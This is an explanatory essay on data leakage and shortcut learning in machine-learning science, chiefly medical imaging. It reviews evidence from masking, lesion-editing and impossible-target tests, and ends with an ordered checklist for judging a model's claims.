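*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the best-known survey of the problem, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 legal studies, and another in 48 of 71 studies in clinical epidemiology. In political science, complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods, but the models no longer did much better once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in four papers.

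These figures don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the list includes only fields where someone looked for it and found it. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on language models in computer security, where researchers often cannot find out what text a model was trained on.

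Some kinds of leakage matter much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, deliberately introduced different faults into the analysis of 2,047 datasets and measured how much each one raised the AUC on average:

| Fault | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Using test cases to set the scale of the measurements | 0.000 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
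| Picking the best of ten model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.016–0.045 |
| Splitting data at random when they change over time | 0.023 |

The figure for picking the best of ten settings is partly genuine because Roth compared that choice with a setting picked at random, and some settings really are better than others. This is probably why the difference persisted even in very large datasets. The figure for changes over time comes from only 14 datasets. All the data were tables, so the figures may differ for images and text.

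Duplicates help flexible models most, because they can memorise individual cases. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) tested programs that search software for passwords and keys that programmers left there by mistake. On a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one program's score fell from 0.89 to 0.77 when the researchers removed exact copies, and to 0.65 when they also removed near-copies.

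### New sites and degraded inputs

Testing at a new hospital is stricter than splitting by site because the new data also come from a different population, often with different equipment and labels. It rules out the possibility that the model relies on quirks of the original hospital, but the model may still rely on context that hospitals share, such as race in chest X-rays.

A poor score at the new hospital is harder to interpret. *Mask of Truth* trained networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on an American one. The AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 depending on the disease, far lower than on the Spanish X-rays. Networks trained on images of the lungs alone reached only 0.53 to 0.60, so shortcuts outside the lungs may not explain the drop. The populations, labels or machines may have been too different.

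Another approach is to degrade the input step by step. If a model reads fine detail, its score should collapse once that detail is gone, as the ink detectors' scores did when researchers coarsened the height maps of the papyri. A score that stays high after that suggests the model is guessing from context. Testers need to know at what scale the evidence disappears. They should also retrain the model at each step, because otherwise a score might drop only because the model wasn't trained on degraded inputs.

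### Covering part of the picture

Masking tests whether a model relies on the part of an image that should contain the evidence. *Mask of Truth* used four-fifths of 93,203 selected chest X-rays to train separate networks on complete images, images with the lungs blacked out and images of the lungs alone, and kept the rest for testing. Even with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, the networks detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85 and pneumonia with at least 0.74. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those three facts don't fully explain the result.

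Some diseases leave signs outside the lungs, so a radiology resident examined a sample of the masked X-rays. He found two of the 35 cases of disease in the pictures without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask followed the outline of the lungs. The networks were evidently using something that a doctor would not, although the sample was small and the resident had not practised on thousands of masked X-rays as the networks had.

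Networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina passed the same test. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks had an AUC of 0.58 or less without the disc, close to guessing, and 0.78 with only the disc. The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs of one group, healthy or ill, and left the other group unchanged. When they enlarged it for the eyes with glaucoma, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Masking had shown that the network used the disc, but did not show which feature of the disc it used.

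A black rectangle on an X-ray may change a model's answer simply because it is unusual. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore covered either the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence or an area of equal size elsewhere. For the three vision-language models that used the X-rays, covering the marked area changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers, while covering the other area changed between 10% and 15%.

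These seemingly low numbers don't necessarily mean that the models were mostly guessing. When two radiologists took the same test on 100 X-rays, covering the marked rectangle changed 38% of one's correct answers and only 13% of the other's. The disease was often visible outside the rectangle, and one of the radiologists judged only half of the rectangles to be accurate.

### Editing a single feature

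A more precise test changes only the feature being tested. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to remove lesions from 219 medical images and fill the gaps with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. A model that reads the lesion should change its answer when the lesion is removed, but not after the control edit.

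Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported the finding on 41–62% of the images without the lesion. None of them reported a finding on plain grey pictures. Testing with grey pictures alone would therefore have made the models look much more dependent on the evidence than they were.

But some of these reports may have been correct. Two specialists examined 36 of the edited images without being told which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The software had probably left traces of the lesion or other signs of the disease. On the 20 images where the specialists did not see the finding, the models reported it 43% of the time (95% interval, 32% to 56%). So the problem is real, but its size is uncertain, and more radiologists are still reading the images.

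Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images. After training, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, but it did no better than before on pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without. A developer can therefore train a model to pass a test that uses edited images without improving how it reads real ones.

Software can also add a disease to a normal X-ray. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did this with chest X-rays, adding one finding at a time from a written instruction. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic, and for six of the eight findings the requested change appeared in 89–99% of cases. The researchers then gave the X-rays to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for the others too. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the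 prediction for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models seem to have learned that patients with one visible disease tend to have others.

The editing software had learned the same association, which complicates the result. It also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases when asked to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of cases when asked to add any other disease, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in an edited X-ray may be right. Cooke and colleagues add that the software may make changes that people cannot see. Training on the edited X-rays reduced the models' reliance on other diseases, but the new model tended to overlook a second disease when one was already present.

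### Impossible targets and impossible scores

The beer experiment is a useful test. Researchers can train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images cannot plausibly show. If the network scores as high on that target as on a disease, its disease score is weak evidence that it detected the disease. A low score on the implausible target proves less, because the network may predict the disease from shortcuts that are unrelated to beer. The target must also be unrelated to anything visible in the images, including signs of age and sex.

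If a model's score clearly exceeds the estimated ceiling, either the model had other information or the estimate is wrong, as it was for CIFAR-10. A tester can't tell from a score below the ceiling how the model got it, because a model that uses only the scanner's border can also score well below the ceiling.

### Combining detectors

*SHORTKIT-ML* describes software that combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts. Most check whether a network's internal description of an image, its embedding, contains information about something like sex or race. The researchers tested 12 methods on artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none.

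Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree removed all the false alarms, but this rule would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five methods detected. On real chest X-rays from one hospital, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex, and six or seven detected race. Without the three unreliable methods, three to five of the remaining ten detected sex, and three or four detected race.

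A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, on the embedding. The probe easily detected sex but missed race, so an auditor who used nothing else would have concluded that the embedding contained no information about race. Even when a probe correctly detects information, the network may not use it for a diagnosis.

### Heat maps and explanations

Many papers support their claims with heat maps, which colour the areas of a picture that most influenced the model. These maps can reveal an obvious shortcut, as in *Mask of Truth*, where they showed that a network relied partly on pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts. But in X-rays without lungs, they highlighted areas at the edges of the image for no apparent reason, and they can't localise a cue such as scanner noise, which is spread over the whole picture. For glaucoma, they highlighted the optic disc, though the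 network may have used only its size. Cooke and colleagues also cite studies in which maps stayed almost the same after researchers replaced a network's learned values with random ones, which means that those maps showed outlines in the picture rather than how the network reached its answer.

A written explanation doesn't prove that a model read its input, since models can describe X-rays they never received. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, in which more than a third of the correct answers to clinical picture puzzles came with faulty reasoning, most often about the picture.

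Asking a model how sure it is does not help either. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked area, some of Qwen3-VL's correct answers changed. Its average confidence was 82% for those answers and 94% for the correct answers that did not change. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether persuasion would make a model abandon its diagnoses. Vague doubt overturned 63% of answers based on a real image and 52% of those based on a blank one, so how firmly the model held to an answer did not show whether it had seen anything.

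Explanations and maps are still a good source of ideas to test. For example, maps of retinal photographs provided ideas about how male and female eyes differ.

### When context is fair

Using context is often reasonable, though most of these tests treat it as a fault. A doctor who knows that a patient smokes is right to take this into account. If the ward and the type of X-ray machine help predict which of a hospital's patients will need intensive care, the model should use them, provided that they will be available when it is in use. A test on later patients at the same hospital can confirm that the prediction works, but not that the X-ray itself shows who will need intensive care. The hospital should test the model again whenever it changes its machines or routines.

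*MedQA-MM* (2026) points out that the same cue can be medically valid in one question and a shortcut in another. It therefore treats an automatically flagged cue as only a suspected shortcut. The suspicion is stronger if the model can answer without the picture, and stronger still if removing the cue changes the model's behaviour. The paper considers the shortcut confirmed only when an expert agrees that the cue was not legitimate evidence.

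Whether a result is good or bad can depend on the task. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, swapped the X-rays in 3,199 cases, usually for another X-ray of the same patient, and asked a medical model 14 questions about each. Its answers changed 21% of the time when it had only the X-ray, but 4% of the time when it also had the radiologist's report on the original X-ray. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. Relying on the report is sensible if it describes the X-ray the model is given, but if it describes last month's X-ray, the model will overlook whatever has changed since.

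Even legitimate context can mislead the person who uses the model's answer. Suppose a report makes a tumour 80% likely, which is odds of four to one, and a model outputs "tumour" only by repeating the report. The probability is still 80%, but a doctor who mistakes the output for an independent, equally reliable reading of the X-ray would multiply the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%.

### The order of the tests

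A reader who meets a new claim can apply the tests in this order, starting with those that can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Decide what the claim is. "This model predicts who will fall ill" allows the use of context, while "this X-ray shows who will fall ill" does not.
2. Check how the researchers divided the data, whether they removed duplicates, and whether they chose the model by its test score. Leakage can distort every later comparison. If there is a good estimate of the ceiling, a score above it is a reason to look harder here.
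3. Look for the score of a model trained on the context alone, and for a paired comparison with the full model. If the input adds nothing, the claim to read it has no support. An implausible target, or labels shuffled within each hospital, can show how much hidden context the images contain.
4. Look for a test on later cases or at a new site, whichever is closer to how people will use the model. A claim that is only about prediction needs no further tests if it passes this one.
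5. For a claim about reading, see whether the answers follow the evidence when researchers swap inputs that match in everything else they can control. Removing the input is a weaker substitute.
6. Finally, look for masking or editing of the feature itself, with an equal change elsewhere as a control and experts who have checked the altered images. Pairs of unedited images from the same patient, with and without the feature, are better still if they exist.
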